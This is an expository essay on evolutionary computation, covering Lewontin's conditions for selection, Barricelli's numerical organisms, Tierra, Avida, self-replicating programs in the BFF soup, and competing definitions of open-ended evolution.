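# Whether computers can mimic evolution and improve themselves without end

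## How evolution works and how a computer runs it

Evolutionary computation is the branch of computer science that imitates evolution by natural selection. A program holds a population of candidates, which may be strings of digits, shapes for a nozzle or other programs. It copies them with small changes, and some candidates leave more copies than others. People have run such processes on computers since 1953, sometimes to study life but mostly to solve engineering problems. More recently, programmers have built systems that propose and test changes to their own code. These systems have revived the old question of whether a machine could go on improving itself without end, as life on Earth has gone on producing new kinds of organism. Critics answer that these systems evolve only because people start them, set their goals and judge their results. Some also conclude that machines cannot surpass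 people.

### The conditions for natural selection

The usual short statement of what evolution needs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which he reworded later in the decade roughly as follows:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members.
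3. Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Where all three hold, the variants that reproduce more become more common, and the population changes over the generations.

The 1970 wording instead required fitness itself (roughly, success in leaving descendants) to pass from parent to offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) why this is too strict. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproduction after that. So only the trait has to be heritable.

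Counting offspring can also mislead. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so faster than type B. If A takes one day and B takes two, one individual of each type becomes 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days, even though every individual has the same number of offspring. The third condition therefore has to cover how fast individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring they have. Philosophers have also found populations that meet the conditions but do not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of selection that keeps several variants in balance.

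The three conditions are not specific to living things. Lewontin's wording mentions physiology and behaviour, but he pointed out that the principles leave the mechanism of inheritance open, so any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. One of his examples was an experiment in which Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, but no cells or organisms. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a substance that interferes with copying. With that substance present, the resistant molecules doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary ones every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute.

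The list does not require variation to be random or distinguish natural selection from selective breeding, though people often expect it to do both. Godfrey-Smith holds that Darwinian evolution can work on changes that already tend towards improvement, though selection then explains less of the result. He also considers the distinction between natural selection and selective breeding to have no theoretical importance within biology. Both points matter for machines, because a person often writes the rule that decides which candidates reproduce, and some newer programs make changes that are far from random.

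### Barricelli's numbers

Numbers can meet the conditions for evolution as well as molecules can. The mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli argued in 1954 that Darwin's principle applies to any kind of element that reproduces and undergoes hereditary changes; the English version of his paper is *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). He had already tried the idea on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to George Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, on the evening of 3 March 1953 Barricelli filled part of the computer's tiny memory with random numbers, generated by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck.

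In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe the rules and repeat some of the runs. The world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. At every step, each number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If it landed where another number had been a step earlier, it made a second copy at a distance that depended on that other number, so numbers could help one another reproduce. When two numbers landed on the same cell, a collision rule might replace them with their sum, which served as mutation. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced as a unit. Parasites also emerged that could copy themselves only in the presence of a host.

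Barricelli thought Darwin's principle alone could not explain how a process like biological evolution starts. He proposed that symbiosis, the joining of separate elements into a new whole, was also needed. One can doubt that symbiosis is the answer and still accept his warning that the three conditions produce change, but not necessarily anything as complex as a forest.

Barricelli did not score the numbers in these first runs, but he later added a test. When two groups of numbers were about to reproduce into the same space, the computer used each group as a strategy for a simple game called Tac Tix, and the winner reproduced. Over time the groups played better. Most researchers after him also tested what they evolved. According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), work from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s mainly treated evolution as a practical tool for optimisation, which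 means finding the settings that give the best result.

### The steps of an evolutionary algorithm

This work produced the evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidates, varies them, and makes more copies of the better ones. "Better" means scoring higher on the fitness function, the rule that determines which candidates the program copies. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, reduce the many versions to one loop. The program creates and scores a population, then repeatedly varies, scores and selects candidates until a stopping rule ends the run.

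The programmer must first choose a representation, a way of writing down a candidate so that a computer can alter it. For a chemical plant with pumps and heaters, a candidate might be a list of settings, or a string of zeros and ones in which each block of eight digits stands for one of 256 positions of a valve. A poor representation can make an easy problem hard. The starting population is usually random. The program scores each candidate with the fitness function, which may be a formula, a simulation or a measurement on a real device.

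In the simplest form of selection, the program keeps the best few candidates as parents and discards the rest. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, compare this to the breeding of animals and plants. Some programs let parents compete with their own offspring for a place in the next generation, so the best candidate so far is never lost, but the search may get stuck. Others discard the parents however good they were, which means the results can get worse for a while.

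New candidates come from recombination, which joins parts of two or more parents, and from mutation, which makes small random changes. In a string of bits, a mutation turns a zero into a one or a one into a zero. In a list of measurements, it adds a small random amount to each, and the size of that step matters a great deal. Ingo Rechenberg, one of the founders of the field, found that on two simple test problems the search advances fastest when about one mutation in five is an improvement. In many later versions, each candidate carries its own step size, which also mutates. Candidates with suitable step sizes tend to have better offspring, which inherit the step size, so selection adjusts it as the search runs. The experimenter still sets the number of parents and offspring.

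The loop stops after a set time or when the scores level off. In the magazine article *Machines that Think*, Lemley describes a program that plans the movement of whisky casks between Scottish warehouses. It runs for about 200 generations, after which many more hours of computing might improve the result by half a per cent.

### Two generations by hand

A toy problem shows how the loop works. The candidates are four strings of eight bits, and the fitness function is the number of ones. In each generation, the two highest scorers become parents. The program cuts both at a random point and swaps the ends to make two children, then repeats this at another point to make two more. Each bit of each child has a one-in-eight chance of flipping. The program then discards the parents.

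| Generation | String | Origin | After recombination | Bit flipped | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | random | – | – | 01100100 | 3 |
| | B | random | – | – | 10010110 | 4 |
| | C | random | – | – | 00101000 | 2 |
| | D | random | – | – | 01001101 | 4 |
| 1 | E | first 4 bits of B, last 4 of D | 10011101 | 3rd | 10111101 | 6 |
| | F | first 4 bits of D, last 4 of B | 01000110 | none | 01000110 | 3 |
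| | G | first bit of B, last 7 of D | 11001101 | 7th | 11001111 | 6 |
| | H | first bit of D, last 7 of B | 00010110 | 6th | 00010010 | 2 |
| 2 | J | first 2 bits of G, last 6 of E | 11111101 | none | 11111101 | 7 |
| | K | first 2 bits of E, last 6 of G | 10001111 | 1st | 00001111 | 4 |
| | L | first 6 bits of E, last 2 of G | 10111111 | none | 10111111 | 7 |
| | M | first 6 bits of G, last 2 of E | 11001101 | 4th | 11011101 | 6 |

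The average score rises from 3.25 to 4.25 to 6. All three conditions are met because the strings differ, children take their bits from their parents, and only high scorers have children.

At the start, only A and C had a one as their third bit, and selection discarded both. B and D each had a zero there, so cutting and swapping between them could not restore the one, but a chance flip in E did. Other flips did harm, as in H and K, which scored too low to become parents. In the next generation, J and L would be the parents, and five of the seven possible cuts between them would yield a string of eight ones before any mutation. This run was fairly lucky. With only 256 possible strings, it would also be easy to check them all. Real problems have far too many candidates for that, and the best answer is seldom as obvious from the scoring rule as it is from "count the ones".

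### Where the methods came from

Taylor and colleagues report that the idea of evolution on a computer may have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s, and the methods in use today also have separate origins. Barricelli wanted to watch evolution happen, while Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students in Berlin, wanted to find better shapes. In their decisive experiment of June 1964, they put a jointed plate in a stream of air, changed all its settings slightly at random, and kept the new settings unless they were worse. Their "evolution strategies" work on lists of measurements and rely heavily on mutation. In San Diego, Lawrence Fogel hoped to reach artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines, simple devices that read a symbol, change their internal state and put out another symbol. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through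 a simulation of evolution*, mutated one such machine, scored parent and offspring against a given goal, and kept the higher scorer. John Holland in Michigan proposed "genetic algorithms" as a general model of adaptation. They use strings of bits, as in the example above, and rely mainly on recombination, with mutation in a secondary role. John Koza's "genetic programming", which evolves programs, dates to 1990 according to Altenberg (2016) in *Evolutionary Computation*. The programs are written as branching trees of operations so that one can take a branch from another. The older schools had little contact until the early 1990s, when, according to Eiben and Schoenauer in *Evolutionary Computing*, people began to see them as "dialects" of one technology.

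### Some terms from machine learning

Many recent systems combine this loop with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself using data or experience. A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to continue text and code, using large amounts of both, and often train it further on tasks. A *frozen model* keeps the same weights after training while the software around it changes.

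*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It usually alters a single learner, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds a population. In *self-play*, a system learns from games or tasks it plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. An *evaluator* is any test, program, model or person that determines whether a candidate is good. A fitness function is one kind of evaluator. The artist William Latham was the evaluator for his program Mutator, which, in Lemley's account, showed him nine variants of a shape and made nine more from whichever he liked best.

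### Two claims in one dispute

People wrote the whisky program and supplied its starting population and its fitness function, which defines what counts as a good plan. Lemley observes that evolution on a computer is only as good as these two things. Yet after one person with the program replaced five full-time employees who had drawn up the plans by hand, warehouse efficiency nearly doubled. Those figures come from a popular article that relies on the software's vendor, but Beyer and Schwefel report something similar from the laboratory. Early evolution strategies produced a nozzle for hot water that was so oddly shaped, and worked so unexpectedly well, that it took a while for anyone to understand the flow inside it.

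The argument that machines cannot surpass people because people set them going therefore rests on two claims. The first is that evolving machines depend on people. This is a question of fact, and the answer may vary between systems and between parts of one system, since the person who starts a run may not be the one who scores the results. The second is that anything that depends on people cannot surpass them. Listing what people supplied cannot establish this, because even a complete list doesn't show how good the results may become. The argument fails if the second claim is false, even if the first is true.

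## Whether digital evolution is real evolution or a simulation of it

Asking whether evolving machines depend on people assumes that they evolve. A computer can calculate the path of a storm without producing a storm, and a program that copies and mutates strings of digits might likewise only calculate what evolution would do. Some critics, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, deny that machine evolution is possible.

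### Simulations and instances

A simulation represents a process, while an instance is a case of the process happening. Whether a computer can produce an instance depends on what the process consists of. A weather program only simulates a storm, because rain is falling water and the program has none. A pocket calculator really adds, since addition is getting from two numbers to their sum.

The cognitive scientist Harnad (2012) argues that a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house, because heating is a physical process and not a computation. He thinks the same is true of thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he argues that having a mind depends only on a pattern of causes and effects, so a computer with the right pattern would have a mind. This question is hard to settle for minds because people disagree about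 what thinking consists of. It is easier for evolution because biologists have a short list of what evolution requires.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that "evolution will occur whenever and wherever three conditions are met". His conditions are close to Lewontin's and, like them, do not require cells or DNA. *Introduction to digital evolution* adds that nobody would call evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals, since the process is the same even though the material differs.

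Some programs about evolution fail this test. A program that adds two to a count of rabbits each spring is a simulation, because no rabbits are born. But when a program in memory copies itself twice, two more copies of it actually exist.

The philosopher Robert Pennock, who worked on one of the systems below, concludes in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that digital evolution simulates the evolution of organic life and is also an instance of evolution. A simulation always captures some properties of its target and omits others, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. The philosopher Huneman argues that evolutionary simulations can offer only candidate explanations of patterns in the living world, because they isolate a process that in nature is mixed with many others.

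The case against digital evolution being real starts from the question of what digital organisms are, and Olson (1997) considers several answers in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*. If a digital organism is a pattern of pure information, it cannot change or do anything, because only particular copies of a pattern can. If it is an electrical process, then an elephant's metabolism should also count as a living thing, in addition to the elephant. Olson thinks the most defensible answer is that the organism is a physical object made of parts of the computer's hardware, though he finds this strange.

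Olson criticizes the claim that programmers can create life, but his first point also applies to evolution. The copies of a program can reproduce, unlike the program in the abstract, because each copy occupies particular memory cells at a particular time. The copies vary and multiply, and they don't need to be alive to do so, just as Spiegelman's RNA molecules didn't.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to "synthesize rather than simulate" life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he objected that the candidates in most evolutionary programs are only data. They cannot copy themselves, so the surrounding program has to do it, and the programmer must decide in advance which ones it will copy. In Ray's system, Tierra, the organisms are programs that copy themselves.

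Tierra runs on a virtual computer, one imitated in software, because Ray feared that self-copying code on a real machine might evolve into something like a virus. Almost any random change breaks a program written in an ordinary machine language, so he designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a place in the code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address.

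Each run starts with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* how it reproduces:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
2. It asks for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
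4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a virtual processor of its own, and then starts on another copy.

The programs take turns running. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" starts removing them, generally the oldest first, although programs that make many errors are removed sooner. Random bit flips create variation. A program can read and execute another's code but cannot overwrite it.

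This last rule made parasites possible. In Ray's example, flipping one bit in the ancestor changes the pattern that marks its copying procedure into the pattern that marks the ancestor's end. The mutant measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces offspring that lack the copying procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But when one of them searches for the procedure, the search continues into neighbouring code, and if an ancestor is close enough, the parasite uses the ancestor's procedure to copy itself.

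Later, some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processors of parasites and made them copy the hyper-parasite instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours appeared next, followed by cheats that exploited this cooperation. In a separate, longer run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a shortcut that human programmers also use.

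Ray wrote no fitness function for Tierra. A program left more descendants if it copied itself quickly, avoided errors and coped with its neighbours. Ray did choose how processor time depended on a program's length, which could make selection favour short programs, long ones or neither, but nothing in his rules referred to parasites or resistance. A process can be real evolution and still stop producing new forms, so whether Tierra could have kept producing them is a separate question.

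### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida also uses self-copying programs, but it rewards them for doing particular tasks. Lenski and colleagues used it to study how evolution can produce a feature that needs many parts working together. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a handwritten program, which was 50 instructions long and written in a language of 26 instructions. Fifteen of the program's instructions did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing when a program copied it, and each whole copy had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its parent.

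A program could get extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings with every bit correct. The two simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a one wherever they match and a zero wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The language had only one logic instruction, *nand*, which gives a zero if both inputs are ones and a one otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nands*, along with instructions that move the strings in and out in the right order.

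The researchers ran the experiment with different sets of rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones (36 combinations) | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, even though the populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Yet no particular simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations. Programs needed some useful intermediate steps, but those steps could vary widely.

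In the lineage the team studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The mutation just before it had knocked out a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. That mutation was still necessary for EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

Lenski and colleagues expected readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good defense of the claim that selection can build something complex, but it doesn't fully address the role of the designers, who chose the functions and set the rewards. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced it would have been harmful.

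The researchers did not, however, write the programs that performed EQU. The 23 lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach it, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough, and their solutions relied on 17 to 43 instructions. Avida therefore resembles selective breeding more than Tierra does. If Godfrey-Smith is right that the difference between breeding and natural selection has no theoretical importance, Avida is still a case of evolution.

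### Self-copying programs from random code

In both Tierra and Avida, a person wrote the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tried starting without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their language, BFF. Two of these instructions copied a single byte from one place to another, but none copied a whole program.

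The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result, and cut it in half again. The code could overwrite itself and its partner, so both programs might change. There was no fitness function. The researchers looked for a sudden rise in a measure based on how compressible the soup of programs was, because a soup full of copies is far more repetitive than a random one.

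In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds. A typical self-copying program was a short loop that copied one byte, moved to the next and repeated until it had overwritten its partner. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutation. In another 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, self-copying programs took over only three soups. The team concluded that these programs came mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from a lucky starting soup or mutation.

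The effect also appeared outside BFF, with the instructions of the Z80, a real computer chip. There, early self-copiers often gave way to better ones that used the chip's instructions for copying blocks of memory. The effect did not appear in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, probably too many to arise by chance.

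Random search had produced self-copying programs before. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found some among random programs in the language Lisp. Chance turned out to matter in BFF too. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a team that includes two of the original researchers, built a detector that tests whether an individual program can copy itself repeatedly. They could then record when the first self-copier appeared, even if it never spread, and compare the soup with plain random sampling:

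| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

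Random sampling was slower than the soup when all bytes were equally likely, and much faster when instructions were more common. Mutating programs a few bytes at a time was also faster than the soup with a well-chosen mix of bytes, and far slower without one. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. People supplied the mixes that worked best, but a hint as small as making half the bytes instructions produced a tenfold gain.

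This corrects the 2024 account of how the first self-copiers arise, but the finding that they can arise without anyone writing them still stands. Programs also still need to interact in order to spread, because a random program that never meets another has nowhere to put its copies. Natural selection cannot begin until something copies itself, and the competition among self-copiers that follows meets the conditions for evolution.

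### Whether fixing the rules fixes the outcome

The designers of all three systems made many of the choices that physics and chemistry make for organic life:

| | Tierra | Avida | BFF soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | one handwritten program | 3,600 copies of a handwritten program | 131,072 random strings |
| Language | 32 instructions | 26 instructions | 10 instructions |
| Space | about 60,000 instructions | 3,600 places | 64 bytes per program |
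| Errors | one bit flip per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, plus background flips | 0.25% per instruction copied, plus insertions and deletions | 0.024% mutation rate, or none |
| Removal | old and error-prone programs | a newborn replaces a neighbour or its parent | programs overwrite one another |
| Rewards for tasks | none | nine logic functions | none |

Fixed rules do not by themselves make a process a simulation. Organisms evolve under laws of chemistry that they did not choose, and their evolution is still real. Ray designed his language to tolerate mutation, whereas nobody is known to have picked the laws of chemistry so that evolution would work. This is a reason to give Ray part of the credit for what evolved in Tierra, but his programs still varied, inherited and reproduced at different rates.

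Rules can nevertheless almost determine a result, and the choice of language can decide whether evolution starts at all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested a version of the language Forth in which a single one-byte instruction can copy itself into the neighbouring program. Self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds, as one would expect when copying is that easy. In SUBLEQ, by contrast, no self-copiers arose unaided, though they spread when the researchers inserted one.

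However, the designers specified what evolved afterwards to different degrees. Ray's rules made parasites possible by letting programs run each other's code, but did not require them. Avida's designers specified EQU as a goal and left open how a program would perform it. In the toy problem of eight-bit strings, the fitness function completely specified the winner before the run began.

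## What open-ended means and whether any machine process has been open-ended

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can learn from. Life on Earth is the usual example, and human technology is another. Tierra, a simulation of evolving computer programs, produced parasites, then resistant hosts, then hyper-parasites, but a burst of new forms isn't enough to make it open-ended.

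A process can run for ever without being open-ended. A program that learns rock, paper, scissors against an adapting opponent may keep changing its strategy but only cycle through the same three moves. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, note that a program can go on learning like this without accumulating anything new. Randomness is not enough to make a process open-ended either. Television static never repeats exactly, but a viewer soon has nothing more to learn from it.

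Growing complexity comes closer to defining open-endedness. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) argues that endless novelty requires it, because the possibilities at any one level of complexity eventually run out. But complexity, at least in the sense of having more parts, can grow without novelty. A program that adds an identical room to a maze every minute will make the maze larger for as long as it runs, and each version will be predictable from the earlier ones.

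### Evolutionary activity

Evolution produces new variants all the time, and most of them soon die out. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, therefore count the ones that last, on the assumption that survival is evidence of usefulness. They attach a counter to each component of an evolving system, such as a genotype (one exact version of an organism's inherited code) or a family of animals. The counter goes up by one for every unit of time in which the component exists. They then calculate three statistics:

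- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity. If three families have lasted 10, 4 and 1 million years, the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 15 ÷ 3 = 5.
- *New activity* comes from components that have only just lasted long enough to count as useful. It is the sum of the counters in a narrow band around that threshold, again divided by the diversity.

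To find the threshold in a computer model, the team runs a "neutral shadow" beside it. Whenever an organism reproduces or dies in the model, a randomly chosen one does the same in the shadow. Nothing in the shadow can survive by being better than its neighbours, so only activity above the shadow's level is evidence of adaptation.

The team sorted the long-term behaviour of evolving systems into three classes:

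| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is a model by John Holland in which simulated agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and a tax on the agents' resources, but Echo never reached class 3. Life on Earth did reach it, according to two fossil catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. The team suspected that no artificial system at the time belonged in class 3, which would rule out Tierra.

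The comparison favours life in two ways. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, so the team took a family's presence in the fossil record as evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which can exaggerate the growth in diversity. The team acknowledged the second problem and left it for later work.

Soros and Stanley report that by 2014 Geb, a grid world of evolving creatures, was the only artificial system to have passed the test and qualified as unbounded. They add that no scientist had suggested that any such system matched the creativity of nature, and that critics dispute whether a gene's survival shows that it is useful. If a system can pass the test without persuading people that it is open-ended, lasting innovations are at best one sign of open-endedness.

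### Four necessary conditions

Instead of looking for signs in the results, Soros and Stanley asked what a world must contain for evolution in it to be open-ended. They proposed four conditions:

1. Organisms must meet some minimal but nontrivial criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
2. New organisms must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees made giraffes possible.
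3. Organisms must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents organisms must not limit their size or complexity.

The criterion keeps the population from degenerating into trivial forms. The second condition requires evolution to generate new tasks itself, because no human designer could write an endless sequence of them. The third requires organisms to choose their own interactions. Otherwise someone else would have to anticipate every opportunity, and most opportunities do not exist when the run begins.

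The list leaves out ranking organisms by fitness. Soros and Stanley argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so a program that keeps only the best scorers may throw away the ancestors of something better. The toy problem of eight-bit strings fails the second and fourth conditions, because its goal never changes and it has only 256 possible candidates. The BFF soup may also fail the fourth, since no program in it can exceed 64 bytes, though several programs might in principle form a larger unit.

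To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured, moving creatures. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one attempt to "plant" itself, which succeeds only where the colours it senses are close enough to its own. Successful creatures stay where they are and can reproduce. At first only the coloured border offers suitable places, but later creatures can also plant themselves on the colours of those already planted. In the control runs, creatures could not sense one another, so no new places appeared.

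Soros and Stanley tested this in two worlds, with five normal and five control runs in each, and stopped every run after 50,000 reproductions. The creatures spread to new places and developed new colours in every normal run and in none of the controls. The variance in their positions averaged 1,273 in the normal runs of one world against 380 in the controls, and 1,579 against 625 in the other. These results are good evidence that Chromaria needs the second condition, but weaker evidence that it is open-ended, because the wide variety of paths after 50,000 reproductions may be all there will ever be.

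Soros and Stanley left open whether their conditions are sufficient. Taylor, in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a simple system that its designer, Hintze, says meets every requirement anyone had proposed. If Hintze is right, either a very simple program is already open-ended or the proposed requirements are incomplete.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a definition covering any system, whether or not it evolves. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as organisms, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer uses the artifacts seen so far to predict later ones. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions.

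*Novelty:* ∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T′* > *T* : E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

*Learnability:* ∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t′* with *t* < *t′* < *T* : E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Here *t* is the last artifact the observer has seen, and *T* is the later artifact the observer is trying to predict. The error of the prediction is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E means the average over any chance events in the system. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

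A sequence of artifacts is novel if, for an observer who has seen it up to any time *t*, every later artifact *T* is followed by some artifact *T′* that the observer would predict even less well with the same knowledge. The sequence is learnable if an observer who watches until a later time *t′* before predicting a given artifact always has a smaller expected error than one who stops at *t*.

Suppose an observer who has seen *t* artifacts predicts artifact *T* with an error of *T* − *t*. After ten artifacts, the error is 1 for the eleventh, 10 for the twentieth and 90 for the hundredth, so there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. After nineteen artifacts, the error for the twentieth has fallen from 10 to 1, so both conditions hold.

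They can also hold when the surprises have an upper limit. If the error were 1 − 1/(*T* − *t* + 1), it would be 0.5 for the next artifact, 0.9 for the ninth one ahead and 0.99 for the ninety-ninth, and it would keep rising without reaching 1. A process whose surprises grow by smaller and smaller amounts can therefore satisfy the definition.

Hughes and colleagues use two televisions to show why both novelty and learnability are necessary. The first shows random noise. An observer gradually learns how often each brightness occurs, so the noise is learnable, but after that every future picture is equally hard to predict, so the noise is no longer novel. On the second television, a remote control keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

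### Observers and time horizons

Whether a system is open-ended under this definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs one aircraft after another. A mouse may find every design new but cannot learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and gets better at understanding them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien who already knows all about aircraft understands each design but finds none of them new.

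Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. A system is *finitely* open-ended with horizon τ if both conditions hold for all artifacts up to time τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" gives AdA, a program trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, a horizon of about one month, because novelty then started to level off.

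How long a sequence stays open-ended can also depend on the observer's limits. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles may keep finding them surprising and instructive until their memory is full. After that, they start to forget earlier articles, and they will struggle with the chain rule if they have forgotten what a derivative is. The sequence is then no longer open-ended for them, even though there are more articles to read.

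A machine that went far beyond human understanding would likewise stop being open-ended for people, because they could no longer learn from it. So when people find nothing more to learn from a system, it may have stopped improving, or they may have reached the limit of what they can understand. Open-endedness for people is therefore a poor test of whether machines can surpass them.

Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary language models were not open-ended for any observer able to model their training data. Developers train such a model on a fixed set of data, so this observer would eventually have nothing left to learn from it, as with the noisy television. They allowed that this reasoning fails if developers keep retraining the model on new data, or if the model recombines ideas while an external check tests the results. Their conclusion therefore applies to a model trained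 once and used alone, but not to every system that contains one.

### Whether open-endedness can be measured

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that it is subjective, since observers may disagree about what is new. Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. If the observers are people, for instance, researchers can measure how well people predict the system. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means roughly following Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and gives simpler ones more weight. Whether reasonable observers would agree is an open question.

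The learnability condition is also very strict. Taken literally, it would disqualify a whole sequence if one misleading artifact made a later one harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues offer a weaker version, which requires only that the chance of a longer history failing to reduce the prediction error stay below some small number δ. They do not specify how small δ should be.

Stepney and Hickinbotham make a more basic objection, that an open-ended system will eventually do things that no existing model of it covers, and that any measure based on such a model will miss. They would rather study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness than try to measure it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees with them and argues that some of the measures in MODES, a toolbox for analysing evolving systems, make sense only in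 Avida.

Bedau and colleagues had already seen a form of this problem. Their counters can only follow components that someone has identified in advance, so they would miss a wholly new kind of component. The researchers expected major innovations to show up indirectly. For example, a count of cell types would jump when multicellular life began, even though nobody was counting the new organisms themselves.

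Hughes and colleagues believe that measurement is possible because their observer keeps learning as the system changes, so it doesn't need a fixed list of components. But the observer must still decide which features count towards the error before it knows the system, and an innovation in any other feature would not affect the error. Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection therefore applies less strongly to this definition than to the counters, but it still applies.

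Researchers still disagree about what open-ended means. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds no rigorous definition in the literature and proposes its own, which requires that a learner be able to keep gaining useful information about its environment and keep performing better as a result. By this standard, surprises that an observer can learn from count only if they are useful. *TerraLingua* (2026), which looks for open-endedness in a world inhabited by language models, lists a series of competing criteria.

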